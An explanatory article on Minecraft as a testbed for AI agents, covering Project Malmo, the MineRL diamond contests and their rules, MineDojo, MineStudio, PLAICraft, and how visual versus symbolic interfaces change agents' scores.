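# Minecraft as a sandbox for evaluating AI agents: MineRL, open-world tasks, and visual versus symbolic interfaces

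## Minecraft as a test environment

Minecraft is a sandbox video game from the Swedish company Mojang. It was fully released in 2011 and has sold more than 425 million copies, making it the best-selling video game of all time. Players explore a three-dimensional landscape of cubes, dig up materials, make tools from them and build. AI researchers use the game to test agents, which are programs that repeatedly receive information about the game and choose what to do next. The researchers set a task, such as finding a diamond, and measure how far the agent gets. Some agents receive images of the screen and output key presses, while others receive the game's state as text and send commands. The same AI model can score several times higher with one interface than with the other, so a Minecraft score means little unless the reader knows which interface the agent used.

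### The rules of the game

The world is made of one-metre cubes called blocks, each of a single material such as dirt, wood, stone or iron ore. A player can break almost any block, pick it up and put it down elsewhere. Most blocks stay where the player leaves them, even in mid-air, because gravity acts on only a few kinds.

Minecraft computes its landscape from a number called the world seed, which has 2^64 possible values, more than 18 quintillion. According to the player-written Minecraft Wiki, the same seed always produces the same terrain in the same version of the game. The terrain is divided into chunks, columns 16 blocks long and 16 wide that run from the bottom of the world to the top and contain 98,304 blocks each. The game generates new chunks as the player walks towards them. It loads each chunk and sends it to the player's computer whole, including ore the player has not yet dug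 down to.

Time advances in ticks, twenty a second at normal speed, and a game day of 24,000 ticks lasts twenty minutes. Monsters appear after dark, and at any hour in unlit caves. They include zombies, skeletons, and creepers, which walk up to the player and explode. Players also have to eat. A player who dies drops everything, starts again at a fixed point, and has five minutes to recover the items before they vanish.

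The player carries items in an inventory of 36 slots, plus four for armour. To craft something, the player arranges items from the inventory in the right pattern on a grid. A two-by-two grid is always available, but most tools require the three-by-three grid of a crafting table. These are the rules of survival mode. In creative mode, the player has unlimited materials and normally takes no damage.

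The game has no required goal. The closest thing to an ending is killing the Ender Dragon, which takes a long expedition. The player builds an obsidian portal to the Nether, an underworld of lava, and kills monsters there called blazes for their rods. The player then combines powder from the rods with pearls from another monster, the enderman, to make "eyes" that fly towards a buried stronghold when thrown. Filling a portal frame inside the stronghold with eyes opens a portal to the dragon's islands. The credits roll after the dragon dies, and the player can then keep playing. The fastest human run in an unfamiliar world took 6 minutes and 39 seconds. AI agents killed the dragon in 2026, in runs described in the section on text and code.

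### A scene of play, in the researchers' terms

Suppose an agent starts in a new world at the edge of a wood, shortly before dusk. Its observation is a picture of 64 by 64 pixels with a tree trunk in the middle. It takes an action by holding down the attack button for one tick. After sixty such ticks in a row, a log drops into the inventory, and the experimenter's software gives the agent a reward of one point. The game itself does not keep this kind of score. Meanwhile, a creeper has come up from behind without changing anything in the picture. It explodes and kills the agent, which ends the episode. An episode is one attempt, from the start to whatever condition stops it.

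The agent's policy, the rule (usually a trained neural network) that turns observations into actions, never made it look around. Minecraft is partially observable, meaning that the agent observes only part of the world at a time and has to turn, explore and remember to fill in the rest. An early study of this problem, *Control of Memory, Active Perception, and Action in Minecraft* (Oh, Chockalingam and colleagues, 2016), compared neural networks with and without added memory on tasks designed around the limits of the first-person view.

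If the agent had instead received a line of text listing the creeper three blocks behind it, the world and the danger would be the same, but the problem would be much easier. A visual interface gives the agent screen images, and in its strict form the agent acts only by keyboard and mouse. A symbolic interface gives the agent the game's state as text or data and lets it act through named commands or programs. A mixed interface combines the two.

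Designs that mix visual and symbolic interfaces are easy to mistake for purely visual ones. *The MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Human Priors* (Guss, Codel and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known early contest, in which agents tried to find a diamond. The contest gave agents a 64-by-64-pixel picture and an exact count of the relevant items in the inventory, and let them craft with a single command. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022), from OpenAI, used a strictly visual interface. Its agent saw the screen twenty times a second and had to drag items across the crafting grid with a mouse pointer.

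### From a log to a diamond

Much of the research focuses on one task, in which an agent starts with an empty inventory and must obtain a diamond. The task is long because each material requires a tool made from the previous one. Players call the full set of these dependencies the technology tree.

| Step | Materials | Tool or station |
|---|---|---|
| Crafting table | 4 planks | none |
| 8 sticks | 4 planks | none |
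| Wooden pickaxe | 3 planks, 2 sticks | crafting table |
| 11 cobblestone | mined from stone | wooden pickaxe |
| Stone pickaxe | 3 cobblestone, 2 sticks | crafting table |
| Furnace | 8 cobblestone | crafting table |
| 3 iron ore | mined underground | stone pickaxe |
| 3 iron ingots | 3 iron ore, fuel for 30 seconds | furnace |
| Iron pickaxe | 3 iron ingots, 2 sticks | crafting table |
| Diamond | mined deep underground | iron pickaxe |

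The planks add up to eleven. One log gives four, so three logs are enough and leave one plank over. The recipe needs three smelted items, and a single piece of coal smelts eight, according to the Minecraft Wiki. A player who finds no coal can burn what is left from the same three logs. The spare plank smelts one and a half items, the two spare sticks smelt half an item each, and the wooden pickaxe, which is no longer needed, smelts one, for a total of three and a half. Baker and colleagues saw their trained agent burn its old wooden pickaxes as fuel.

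Baker and colleagues hired proficient players, who took a median of 50 seconds to make a crafting table (about 970 actions at twenty actions a second) and 2.3 minutes to reach stone tools. When given ten minutes to make a diamond pickaxe, they got an iron pickaxe in 57% of attempts and a diamond in 15%. So finding a diamond is partly a matter of luck, even for people who know the game. Guss and colleagues found that iron is about twenty times as common as diamond.

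An agent that presses buttons at random almost never completes even the first step, collecting a log. Breaking a log with bare hands requires holding the attack button for sixty consecutive ticks, and releasing it resets the damage. Baker and colleagues point out that if the agent already faces a tree and presses or releases the button with equal chance at each tick, any given run of sixty ticks succeeds with probability (1/2)^60, or about one in a billion billion. The average wait for the first log would be about 3.7 billion years of play. Later steps are harder still. Crafting uses up materials, so a random player that has turned all its planks into sticks must go back to the trees, and lava or a zombie can wipe out its progress at any point.

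However, the figure of 3.7 billion years depends on the interface and the starting kit. In a wood-cutting task from the same family as the diamond contest, Guss and colleagues recorded a random agent that collected 3.8 logs per episode. The agent started in a forest with an iron axe, which cuts a log in about ten ticks instead of sixty, and random play produces a run of ten presses about once in a thousand tries. They called random exploration "practically impossible" for getting the diamond, so they gave smaller rewards for eleven items along the way.

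Agents can also skip part of the chain by finding items in chests, which the game places in villages and ruins. According to the Minecraft Wiki, a village toolsmith's chest has a 41% chance of containing an iron pickaxe in the Java version. An agent that finds one can skip eight or nine rows of the table, so an evaluation that scores each step needs a rule for skipped steps.

### Project Malmo

Most of this work descends from Project Malmo, a platform that Microsoft released publicly in July 2016. Katja Hofmann, a researcher at the company's laboratory in Cambridge, England, had conceived it about a year earlier, partly out of frustration with platforms built on simpler games, according to Telecom Paris Alumni. *Researchers use Minecraft for AI research* (Linn, 2016) describes Malmo as a modification ("mod") for the Java version of the game, together with code that let agents sense and act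 in it. Malmo could run the game faster than normal and was free for anyone to use. José Hernández-Orallo, an AI evaluation specialist who had tried it in private preview, told Linn that he welcomed a shared world, since researchers had mostly been testing their methods in systems of their own making, where nobody could compare the results.

The experimenter writes a "mission", a file that sets the world, the agent's starting place and equipment, what it can observe, which commands it can send, what earns a reward and what ends the episode. One exercise in Microsoft's *Malmo Platform Tutorial* puts the agent on a path across lava with a diamond block as the goal. The mission can give the agent a list of the names of the nine blocks under and around its feet, such as "lava" or "obsidian". For an agent facing west, the block ahead is always at the same place in the list, so a program of a few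 lines can check that entry and turn the agent away if the entry is "lava".

In a later part of the tutorial, headed "Now without cheating", Microsoft concedes that the list of blocks is arguably a cheat. It says the aim is agents that decide purely on what they see, and shows how to request video at 320 by 240 pixels instead. It describes even the depth map, an image that records how far away each point is, as arguably cheating. The dispute over interfaces is thus as old as the first widely shared platform. Whether the list of blocks is a problem depends on what the experiment tests, though. It does no harm in a test of route planning, but gives away the answer if the agent is supposed to recognise lava.

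Researchers adopted Malmo quickly but used it for small problems. Guss, Houghton and colleagues (2019) complained in *MineRL* that much of the work used toy tasks, with two-dimensional movement, fixed positions or closed-off maps, because existing methods could not handle the game as people play it. They responded with the MineRL package of tasks and recordings, which the next section covers.

### Why this game

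*The Malmo Platform for Artificial Intelligence Experimentation* (Johnson, Hofmann and colleagues, 2016) justifies choosing Minecraft by its complex three-dimensional worlds and endlessly varied play. Later projects have given more specific reasons.

Minecraft can generate new worlds for testing, which makes it hard for an agent to pass by memory. A game with hand-made levels has no such supply. In the diamond contest, Guss and colleagues scored each agent over 500 episodes, each with a fixed seed hidden from entrants. Every entrant therefore faced the same 500 worlds, and none could have learned the way to a particular diamond beforehand.

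Minecraft's long chains of prerequisites give a graded scale of difficulty. An agent that never obtains a diamond may still reach stone or iron, and experimenters can learn from where it stops. Guss and colleagues counted 371 distinct items in the game's hierarchy and estimated that one player would need several hundred hours to obtain them all.

Minecraft also has no single goal, so one program can host tasks in navigation, building, farming, fighting or cooperation (several players can share a world). Baker and colleagues thought this made their results more relevant to ordinary computer use, which is similarly varied and open-ended. However, each research group has to invent its own tasks and scoring, so two "Minecraft scores" may measure entirely different things.

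The *MineRL* collection holds more than 60 million recorded moments of human play, each pairing what the player saw with what the player did. Recordings used to train an agent by imitation are called demonstrations. Baker and colleagues found about 270,000 hours of video on the web and kept 70,000 after filtering. In the wood-cutting task, where the maximum is 64 logs, an agent that learned by trial and error averaged 3.7, no better than chance, while one trained to copy human players averaged 43.9. The written guides complicate evaluation, because a language model that has read them knows the recipes before it starts. The section on scoring takes up this problem.

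Minecraft also has two practical advantages. The first is that researchers can modify it. Malmo is itself a mod, and the organisers of the diamond contest could redraw the same recordings with different textures and lighting to catch agents that had only learned what the usual images look like. The second is that failure is harmless, since an agent that walks into lava loses only its pickaxe and a few minutes of computer time. Guss and colleagues contrast simulated play with self-driving cars, where every trial is expensive.

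### Other games

Most alternatives to Minecraft improve on it in one respect and give up something else. NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987, draws its world in text characters instead of three-dimensional graphics, so it runs far faster, and it has a definite way to win. Crafter, which Danijar Hafner released in 2021, is a two-dimensional miniature of Minecraft with its own path from wood to diamond. It needs so little computing power that someone with a single graphics card can repeat an experiment many times. Both are open source, but neither requires the agent to interpret a three-dimensional scene.

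A very recent alternative, *GTAGym* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026), moves towards realism instead. It rebuilds parts of missions from the crime game *Grand Theft Auto V* as 103 short tasks in a city that runs in a web browser, and adds 47 aiming tasks on still images. The agent sees screenshots and uses a keyboard and mouse, and a program checks the outcome from the state of the simulation. The best model result was 70.9%, from OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra, compared with 89.8% for human players. The model used a harness, which is software that gives a language model prompts, tools, memory and a loop in which to act.

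The results by task type matter more here than the total score. The model completed all the on-foot tasks, which involve the kind of movement Minecraft tests most. It completed 41% of the tasks that required intercepting a moving target and 25% of those that required shaking off pursuers, while people scored above 80% on both. It completed only 8% of the flying tasks, compared with 46% for people. GTAGym offers fast vehicles and purposeful opponents, which the ordinary game of Minecraft largely lacks. However, it has no counterpart to Minecraft's long chain of tools, and its tasks are reconstructions with an altered city plan, so a score in it is not quite a score in the original game. Chen and colleagues say Minecraft platforms already had automatic checking like GTAGym's.

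### Standing objections

The most obvious complaint about Minecraft is that its world is crude. Hernández-Orallo told Linn that it is "very close to the real world in many ways", and Guss and colleagues hoped that methods developed in it would carry over to robots. The comparison is fair for navigation and for acting on incomplete information, but much weaker for handling objects. An agent that masters object handling in Minecraft learns nothing about grip, weight or balance, because a player cuts down a tree by holding a button, the upper trunk stays hanging in the air, and a full inventory can hold over two thousand cubic metres of stone.

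Speed is a more practical worry, because training by trial and error takes a huge amount of play. In the 2020 edition of the diamond contest, as reported in Microsoft's *MineRL sample-efficient reinforcement learning challenge*, entrants could use at most 8 million game steps and four days on one machine. At twenty ticks a second, those steps would take more than four and a half days, so using them all meant running the game faster than normal. Baker and colleagues used about 14 billion frames in one stage of training, equal to 22 years of continuous play. Creating worlds is also slow, so Malmo reuses an old one where it can. Microsoft warns that changes may persist from one mission to the next, so a tree that one agent cut down may be missing for the next agent.

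The last objection is that Minecraft is a commercial product, and its developer, Mojang, decides when it changes. For most of the game's history, Mojang scrambled the names in the Java version's code, so anyone modifying it had to work out what each part did. Mojang eased this in 2019 by publishing a list that matched scrambled names to real ones. In late 2025, it announced in *Removing obfuscation in Java Edition* that it would stop the scrambling altogether after its next major update. Researchers can now read the code far more easily, but the game remains proprietary, and Mojang has already announced a new dimension for 2027. Since the same seed can produce different terrain in different versions, a study needs to report the version number along with its seeds to identify the worlds it used.

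## MineRL and the platforms built after it

MineRL started in 2019 at Carnegie Mellon University to move research from Malmo's small test maps to the game as people play it. The name refers to both a software package that runs Minecraft for an agent and a dataset of recordings of people attempting the same tasks. From 2019 to 2021 the project also ran a yearly contest to find a diamond.

### One step of the simulator

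The package runs a modified copy of Malmo that MineRL's *Towards AI in Minecraft* calls synchronous, meaning that the simulator computes one tick, returns the result and stops until the next action arrives. No game time passes while the agent chooses an action, so a creeper behind it stays frozen even if the choice takes ten seconds. The computer's speed therefore does not affect the score, but the score does not measure whether the agent would keep up with the game at normal speed.

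The agent's program communicates with the simulator through Gym, a convention from OpenAI that lets the same learning program run in many environments. Gym has two main commands. "Reset" starts a new episode and returns the first observation. "Step" takes one action and returns the next observation, the reward earned on that tick, a flag for whether the episode is over, and any extra information. An experiment calls reset once, then calls step until the flag marks the episode as over.

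MineRL's *General Information* lists what passes in each direction in the early diamond task:

| Direction | Field | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| In | Eight buttons | forward, back, left, right, jump, sneak, sprint, attack |
| In | Camera | degrees to turn the view, vertically and horizontally |
| In | Craft | planks, sticks, torch or crafting table, by name |
| In | Craft nearby | furnace, axe or pickaxe, by name |
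| In | Smelt nearby | iron ingot or coal, by name |
| In | Place, equip | a block to put down, a tool to hold |
| Out | Image | 64 by 64 pixels, in colour |
| Out | Inventory | exact counts of 18 kinds of item |
| Out | Held item | its kind and how worn it is |
| Out | Reward and end flag | points for a new item, whether the episode is over |

Suppose the agent stands at a crafting table with three planks and two sticks. It sends an action in which "craft nearby" is set to "wooden pickaxe" and everything else is off. The game advances one tick and returns a new picture, which may look almost the same as the last one, and an inventory with one wooden pickaxe and no planks or sticks. If this is the agent's first wooden pickaxe of the episode, it also gets a reward of 8. The agent hardly needs the picture here, because it can determine from the inventory counts that it has the materials and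 that the command worked.

The observation fields also change from task to task. In the wood-cutting task the agent receives only the image, while in the navigation task it also receives a compass angle that points near the goal. An agent built for one MineRL task may therefore need changes to work on another, and two MineRL scores may come from different interfaces even when the software version is the same.

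### From named commands to the mouse

Version 1.0 removed most of these shortcuts. By default, the agent gets an image of 640 by 360 pixels and no inventory counts. According to MineRL's *General Information* page for that version, the agent has 23 buttons and a camera control. One button opens the inventory as a window on the screen, and while a window is open, the camera control moves the mouse pointer. Making the same pickaxe took a single step in earlier versions, but now the agent has to open the crafting table, recognise small pictures of planks and sticks, drag them into the right squares and take out the result. Any slip of the pointer along the way can spoil the recipe.

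The project's own comparison, MineRL Versions, gives the game release and relative speed of each:

| MineRL version | Minecraft version | Crafting in the diamond task | Speed | Contests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3.7 | 1.11.2 | by named command | fastest | Diamond 2019 and 2020 |
| 0.4.4 | 1.11.2 | by named command | about 30% slower | Diamond and BASALT 2021 |
| 1.0.0 | 1.16.5 | by mouse | slower than both | BASALT 2022 |

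BASALT is a sister contest for tasks that have no exact success test. None of the diamond contests ran on version 1.0, so all their scores come from a mixed interface. If a paper reports a result "in MineRL" without the version number, readers can't tell whether the agent could craft with a mouse. Version 1.0 gives the agent a human player's screen and controls but not the same time pressure, because the game still waits for the agent between ticks.

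### Recordings that can be redrawn

The MineRL team recorded the game's network traffic rather than ordinary video, which permanently fixes what the player saw. When someone plays on a server, the player's copy of the game and the server exchange small messages, called packets, about everything that happens, such as a block breaking or a zombie moving. *MineRL* describes a plugin that saved all of them. To make training data, the team sends the saved packets, in order, to a copy of Minecraft, which redraws the scene. The team can then change the resolution, textures, lighting or camera position, attach facts about the game's state to each picture, or swap the functions of items to test whether an agent has learned more than fixed recipes.

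Members of the public found the server on ordinary Minecraft server lists, gave consent on a web page, installed the plugin and chose a task. The team paid them in the server's game currency, in proportion to the reward they earned. In free play, the team paid only for time spent, to avoid pushing players towards the researchers' goals.

The 60 million state-action pairs, one per tick, come from 1,002 player sessions. *MineRL* gives the total as "500+ hours", though 60 million ticks at twenty a second is about 830 hours. Each state contains the picture, the inventory, the player's health, the distance to the goal and details of any open window. Each action contains the keys, mouse movements and clicks, and a summary such as "crafted a wooden pickaxe". The summary lets an agent with a craft command learn from people who crafted by mouse.

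The recordings cover six set tasks and free play in survival mode. In the set tasks, players walk to a spot about 64 blocks away, collect 64 logs, or obtain an iron pickaxe, a diamond, cooked meat or a bed. In free play, players together covered more than 24 million square metres. Most recordings of the set tasks count as expert play, which the team defined by the average times of people with at least five years' experience. The team kept the rest, which come from weaker players, for methods that learn from imperfect examples.

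Much of this material is now hard to get. According to a June 2024 notice in the project's README, reproduced on the software index Ecosyste.ms, the original download sites are down. The replacement, *MineRL 2019 Datasets* (2024), contains 8.6 gigabytes of partial backups, compared with 130 gigabytes for the original low-resolution edition. Anyone who repeats an early experiment today probably has to start from these backups.

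### What the contest rules were for

Guss, Milani and colleagues (2021), in *Towards robust and domain agnostic reinforcement learning competitions*, wanted the MineRL contests to test whether a general learning method could find a diamond with little practice, a modest computer and no help from its designer's knowledge of Minecraft. Most of the rules blocked easier ways to get a high score.

An agent earned 1 point for its first log, 2 for planks, 4 each for a stick and a crafting table, 8 for a wooden pickaxe, 16 for cobblestone, 32 each for a furnace and a stone pickaxe, 64 for iron ore, 128 for an ingot, 256 for an iron pickaxe and 1,024 for the diamond. The full chain was worth 1,571 points. Each item counted once per episode, so collecting more logs earned nothing. Because the rewards rose so steeply, occasional progress towards the diamond could outscore reliable success at the early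 steps. This also makes average scores hard to interpret. An agent that gets every item up to the furnace and stone pickaxe in every episode averages 99 points, and an agent that makes an iron pickaxe in 18% of episodes and scores nothing in the rest averages about the same.

Teams could train their agents for at most 8 million game steps, enough for 444 episodes of the maximum fifteen minutes. The organisers allowed six days of computing in 2019 and four days on a machine with one graphics card in 2020 and 2021. These limits stopped teams from winning by buying more computing power. Steps that an agent skipped still counted towards the 8 million, so a team could not train for longer by having its agent look at only every fourth frame.

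In the final round, teams submitted their training code and the organisers trained each agent from scratch. According to *Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2020), the organisers deleted any file above 4 megabytes so that nobody could hide a trained network in a submission, and they cut off the submissions' network access. They also trained and tested the agents with textures that no team had seen, so a program written to spot trees by a particular shade of brown would fail.

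In the first contest, the labels on actions and inventory items were still readable, and competitors put much effort into simplifying the list of actions by hand. All nine top teams cut it down in some way. For 2020, the organisers therefore scrambled everything except the image. The agent received the inventory as 64 unlabelled numbers and had to output its actions as another 64 numbers.

To do the scrambling, Guss and colleagues trained a pair of neural networks. For actions, the encoder g turns a real action y, from the set X of valid actions, into a point in a 64-dimensional box Z, and the decoder f turns points back into actions. Training minimises

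L = average over y of [ d(f(g(y)), y) + hinge(g(y), Z) ] + average over z of [ hinge(f(z), X) ]

The first term, d, measures how far the recovered action differs from the original, so keeping it small ensures that no action is lost. Each "hinge" is zero inside the permitted set and grows with distance outside it. The first hinge keeps the encoded actions inside the box, and the second keeps any point z an agent might pick from the box close to a valid action. A second pair of networks did the same for the inventory. An agent can still learn from examples that points in a certain region of the box make planks, but its designer can no longer write "if there is a log, make planks". The organisers changed the scrambling for the final round, so deciphering the first version did not help.

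Written rules covered what the software could not enforce, and they separated knowledge of Minecraft from knowledge of learning in general. According to the *NeurIPS 2020* page of AIcrowd, the company that hosted the contest, participants could not add rewards for approaching "tree-like objects" but could add rewards for reaching any unfamiliar situation. They could not hand-code an action such as "walk forward for 2 seconds". They could use networks trained on ordinary photographs, but not networks trained on Minecraft.

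Teams found ways around the scrambling that the rules allowed. Many grouped the scrambled actions of human players into clusters and let the agent choose among the cluster centres, which gave it a short list of actions even though no one knew what each one did. One team used 150 clusters because using fewer left out some rare but essential actions. Another team noticed that a large jump in the inventory numbers marks an important moment, whatever the numbers mean, and trained its network with more emphasis on those moments in the recordings. Guss and colleagues admit that the scrambling had a more basic limit, since competitors still knew that the game was Minecraft. Competitors chose methods that divide a long task into stages because they knew the task had stages.

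### Three years of results

| Year and track | Best valid score | Team | Diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 61.61 | CDS | none |
| 2020 | 39.55 | HelloWorld | none |
| 2021 Research | 76.97 | X3 | none |
| 2021 Intro | 645.55 | WinOrGoHome | 21 in 100 episodes |

The team cit-ec.de originally won in 2020 with a score of 72.51, but the organisers later disqualified it for breaking the rules, according to a footnote in *MineRL Diamond 2021 Competition* (Kanervisto, Milani and colleagues, 2022). The 2020 report still lists the team as the winner.

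Scores fell in 2020, when the organisers introduced the scrambling. The nine best teams of 2019 averaged 25.84 in the final round, while the six valid teams that scored anything in the 2020 final averaged 12.5. The drop suggests that hand-tailored actions had accounted for much of the 2019 scores, but the scrambling may not explain all of it. The organisers had also cut the computing time by a third, and they thought the pandemic had reduced the number of entries.

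In 2021 the organisers kept the strict contest as the Research track and added an Intro track, which had readable labels, set no limit on training and allowed hand-written behaviour. Both tracks used the same task and the same small image, and two teams did well in both. WinOrGoHome scored 645.55 in the Intro track and 22.97 in the Research final, so the rules alone could apparently change a team's score by a factor of 28. X3 scored 442.38 in the Intro track and 76.97 in the Research final.

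WinOrGoHome's Intro agent chose from 20 actions that the team designed, and the software blocked some of them when they made no sense. The agent learned by trial and error over 2.5 billion frames, more than 300 times the Research budget. X3 went further and scripted every stage by hand except chopping trees, which its agent learned from recordings. The agent made an iron pickaxe in 70% of runs and found a diamond in 10%.

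The winning model's 21 diamonds in 100 episodes may overstate its typical performance, because the contest ranked each team by its best submission. Kanervisto and colleagues put the model's usual average score at just above 560. With only 100 episodes, chance alone could also move the diamond rate by about eight percentage points either way. The rate isn't directly comparable to the 15% that OpenAI's hired players achieved, because they had ten minutes instead of fifteen and had to craft with a mouse.

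Kanervisto and colleagues trace much of the gap between the tracks to the wooden pickaxe. To make one, an agent has to craft a table, place it, look at it and give the right command. It needs to do this only once per episode, so a learning program sees very few examples, and the Research agents' success dropped sharply at this step. A person can program the step with a single if-then statement. Finding a tree and walking up to it is hard to program by hand but happens often enough for an agent to learn. The contests are therefore better evidence of how agents learn rare steps from limited data than of whether AI can find diamonds in Minecraft.

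In one of the Research entries, the team SneakySquids started from a pretrained language model, an approach also used in later work. They took GPT-2, which had been trained on ordinary text, and trained it further to predict human players' actions from the last ten seconds of play. The entry came third with a score of 14.35. The team found that the pretrained model learned faster and scored higher than similar networks trained from scratch, even though its original training text had no obvious connection to playing Minecraft.

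### MineDojo: thousands of tasks and a library

The diamond contest tests one path through the game. *MineDojo* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2022) extends the MineRL code to cover far more of it, including the Nether and the dragon's islands. It also gives the agent the same observations and actions in every task, whereas MineRL's interface changes with the task.

Its collection has 1,581 "programmatic" tasks and 1,560 "creative" ones. A programmatic task consists of a goal in English, optional hints, a starting situation, a function that reads the game's true state and returns success or failure, and in a few cases a finer-grained reward. These tasks cover survival, gathering, tool-making and combat, and include MineRL's diamond task as "obtain 1 diamond". The team generated the programmatic goals from templates, varying the terrain, quantity or starting equipment, so the tasks involve far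 fewer than 1,581 distinct skills. Creative tasks, such as building a haunted house with a zombie inside, have no exact test for success. The team wrote 216 of these, took 1,042 from YouTube tutorials and generated 302 with the language model GPT-3.

Few experimenters can run the full MineDojo task suite. Fan and colleagues suggest 64 starter tasks with 100 episodes each, and they trained their own agents on only 12. A MineDojo score therefore needs a list of the tasks used, just as a MineRL score needs the version number.

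MineDojo also includes a library of online material about Minecraft: more than 730,000 narrated YouTube videos, totaling 33 years of footage and 2.2 billion words of transcript, 6,735 wiki pages, and 340,000 Reddit posts with 6.6 million comments. The library is much larger than MineRL's set of recordings but less direct as training material, because YouTube videos do not record which keys the player pressed. Fan and colleagues used the videos to train a model to score how well sixteen frames of play match a written goal, then rewarded agents for high scores. Agents trained with this reward succeeded at hunting cows 83.5% of the time, compared with 48.3% for a hand-written reward, but at shearing sheep only 12.1% of the time, compared with 52.3%. The experiments did not use the wiki or Reddit material.

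MineDojo's interface is richer than MineRL's. Besides the image, *Observation Space* lists the agent's full inventory and coordinates, the direction and distance of whatever hurt it, whether a crafting table is nearby, and the names of the blocks in a 3×3×3 cube around it. The page compares this cube to how people perceive the blocks around them, which is fair in an open field. In a narrow tunnel, however, some of the 27 positions lie inside solid rock, so the list could include a diamond that a player could not see. MineDojo's *Action Space* gives the agent a single command to craft any of 244 numbered options, and smelting works the same way. The view turns in steps of 15 degrees.

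Experimenters can choose how much of MineDojo's observation data to give an agent, and recent studies differ widely. *You Live More Than Once* (2026) switches off the image. Its agent receives text describing what imaginary rays cast from its position hit, and it writes programs that combine MineDojo's basic movements. The paper warns that its results are not directly comparable with those of agents that see images or use Mineflayer, the JavaScript library for controlling a player. *Player-1* (2026) uses a fixed selection of 100 MineDojo tasks with three attempts at each. Its model scored 51.67% when it learned from demonstrations before practising by trial and error, and 16.67% with practice alone. Both papers use MineDojo as their test but measure different abilities.

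### MineStudio: the human interface with the tools included

MineDojo added tasks but moved away from what a player sees and does. In *MineStudio*, Cai, Mu and colleagues (2024) went back to screen images, keyboard and mouse. They argue that agents built on Mineflayer "oversimplify the Minecraft problem". They also complain that researchers were spending their time connecting a simulator from one project to data from another and training code from a third, and that some of that code had never been released.

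MineStudio combines seven components in one package: a simulator, data storage, model templates, training from recordings, training by trial and error, tools for running many agents at once, and a benchmark. It includes several published agents in a common format, so experimenters can run them under identical conditions. The data component cuts long recordings into short clips, which load much faster than whole videos and take up less space than separate images.

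Experimenters change the simulator through "callbacks", short pieces of code that run at set moments, such as the start of an episode or after each step. *MCU* (2023), a benchmark that runs on MineStudio, uses them to place animals and monsters, reset the world quickly and compute rewards. Callbacks can also change what the agent observes, so using MineStudio does not guarantee a strictly visual interface either. The package's documentation, CraftJarvis' *General Information*, shows that each step also returns the surrounding blocks, nearby creatures, the player's position and counts of items crafted and blocks mined. Experimenters need these data to check success automatically, but have to keep them from the agent.

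In a table comparing the platforms, Cai and colleagues list MineRL's interface as "original", meaning the same as a human player's. That is true only of version 1.0. The diamond contests ran on the versions with craft commands, which by the table's standard belong in the "modified" column with MineDojo.

### PLAICraft: people playing together

MineRL and MineDojo divide play into separate episodes, and their data contain almost no conversation between players. *PLAICraft* (He, Weilbach and colleagues, 2025) recorded people on a shared server whose world had run for two years without a reset. Buildings and players' belongings persist between sessions, and players can talk by voice to others nearby in the game. Some formed teams and built bases together, and a few stole from each other.

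The team collected more than 13,300 hours of recordings from over 18,000 people and released 5,525 hours from 232 players. The recordings contain five streams with matching timestamps: the screen at 1280 by 720 pixels and 30 frames a second, the game's sound, the player's microphone, the mouse and the keyboard. The mouse and keyboard streams have 100 readings a second, five times the game's tick rate. Researchers can therefore study, for instance, how quickly a player turns round when someone calls out.

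Participants connected through a web browser to a rented computer that ran both the game and the recording software. They had no assigned task, but the researchers encouraged them to interact. A language model assessed how much each person interacted with others, and those who did well received extra time to play alone. The recordings therefore likely contain more conversation than ordinary play on a public server.

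Unlike the other platforms, PLAICraft is a set of recordings with tests of object recognition, spatial judgement, language understanding and memory of earlier events. It has no reward and no reset command to start many agents from the same position. Its video is a screen recording, so researchers can't re-render it with new textures as the MineRL team could with its packets. He and colleagues accepted these limits in order to capture long-term memory and interaction with other players, which a fifteen-minute single-player episode cannot provide.

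### What researchers use in 2026

The original MineRL package has largely stopped changing. In March 2025, when Ecosyste.ms last copied its record, the latest code change was from that January and 234 reported issues were open. Researchers still widely use its interface through the agents built on it. *GROOT* (2023) chose the Minecraft 1.16.5 version of MineRL because two earlier agents, STEVE-1 and OpenAI's VPT, had used it and because it stays close to what a human player sees and does. MineStudio includes all three agents. *World2Minecraft* (2026) describes many recent works as built on MineStudio, and adds more realistic graphics to narrow the gap between Minecraft's blocks and real rooms.

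MineDojo is also still in use, as the studies from May and October 2026 show. Researchers who want a long list of tasks with automatic checks tend to choose MineDojo, while those who train agents to use a keyboard and mouse tend to choose MineStudio. Minecraft 1.16.5 came out in January 2021, so the agents that share it play a version several years out of date. Mojang has since changed where ores lie underground, so a diamond rate measured in 1.16.5 may not hold in the current release.

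None of these simulators is fast. Kanervisto and colleagues put the early MineRL at no more than 300 steps a second for one copy of the game, about fifteen times normal speed, and version 1.0 is slower. At that speed, one copy would take a little over seven hours to run the 8 million steps of the Research track, but more than three months to run the 2.5 billion frames behind the first diamonds. Cai and colleagues say they sped up MineStudio's rendering, but give no figure for steps per second.

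*CrafterDojo* (2025) compares MineDojo with a fast version of Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional game based on Minecraft, on the same computer over ten episodes. Crafter started new episodes faster and ran more steps per second, both alone and with an agent attached. The comparison without an agent is fairer, because the Minecraft agent's network had 71 million parameters and the Crafter agent's had 15.9 million. Researchers who need many training runs have good reason to test an idea in Crafter first, although they give up the three-dimensional view.

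## Playing from pixels with keyboard and mouse

An agent with a strictly visual interface has to read everything off the screen. To count its planks, it must open the inventory and read the number beside a small icon. OpenAI's Video PreTraining (VPT) set the format for this kind of play in 2022, and many later agents use a version of it.

### The frame and the buttons

Baker and colleagues rendered the game at 640 by 360 pixels and shrank each frame to 128 by 128, the smallest size at which the contents of the crafting window were still recognisable. The frame keeps the on-screen indicators for health (hearts) and hunger (drumsticks), as well as the hotbar, a row of nine slots holding items the player can equip with one key. It also shows the player's hand and, when a window is open, the mouse pointer.

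The agent acts at every tick, 20 times a second. It has 20 buttons: four for walking, nine for the hotbar slots, and seven for jumping, sneaking, sprinting, attacking, using an item, dropping an item and opening the inventory. VPT sorts mouse movement into 11 horizontal and 11 vertical bins. The bins are narrow for small movements and wide for large ones, so the agent can use the same set of actions to move the pointer onto a crafting slot or make a large turn.

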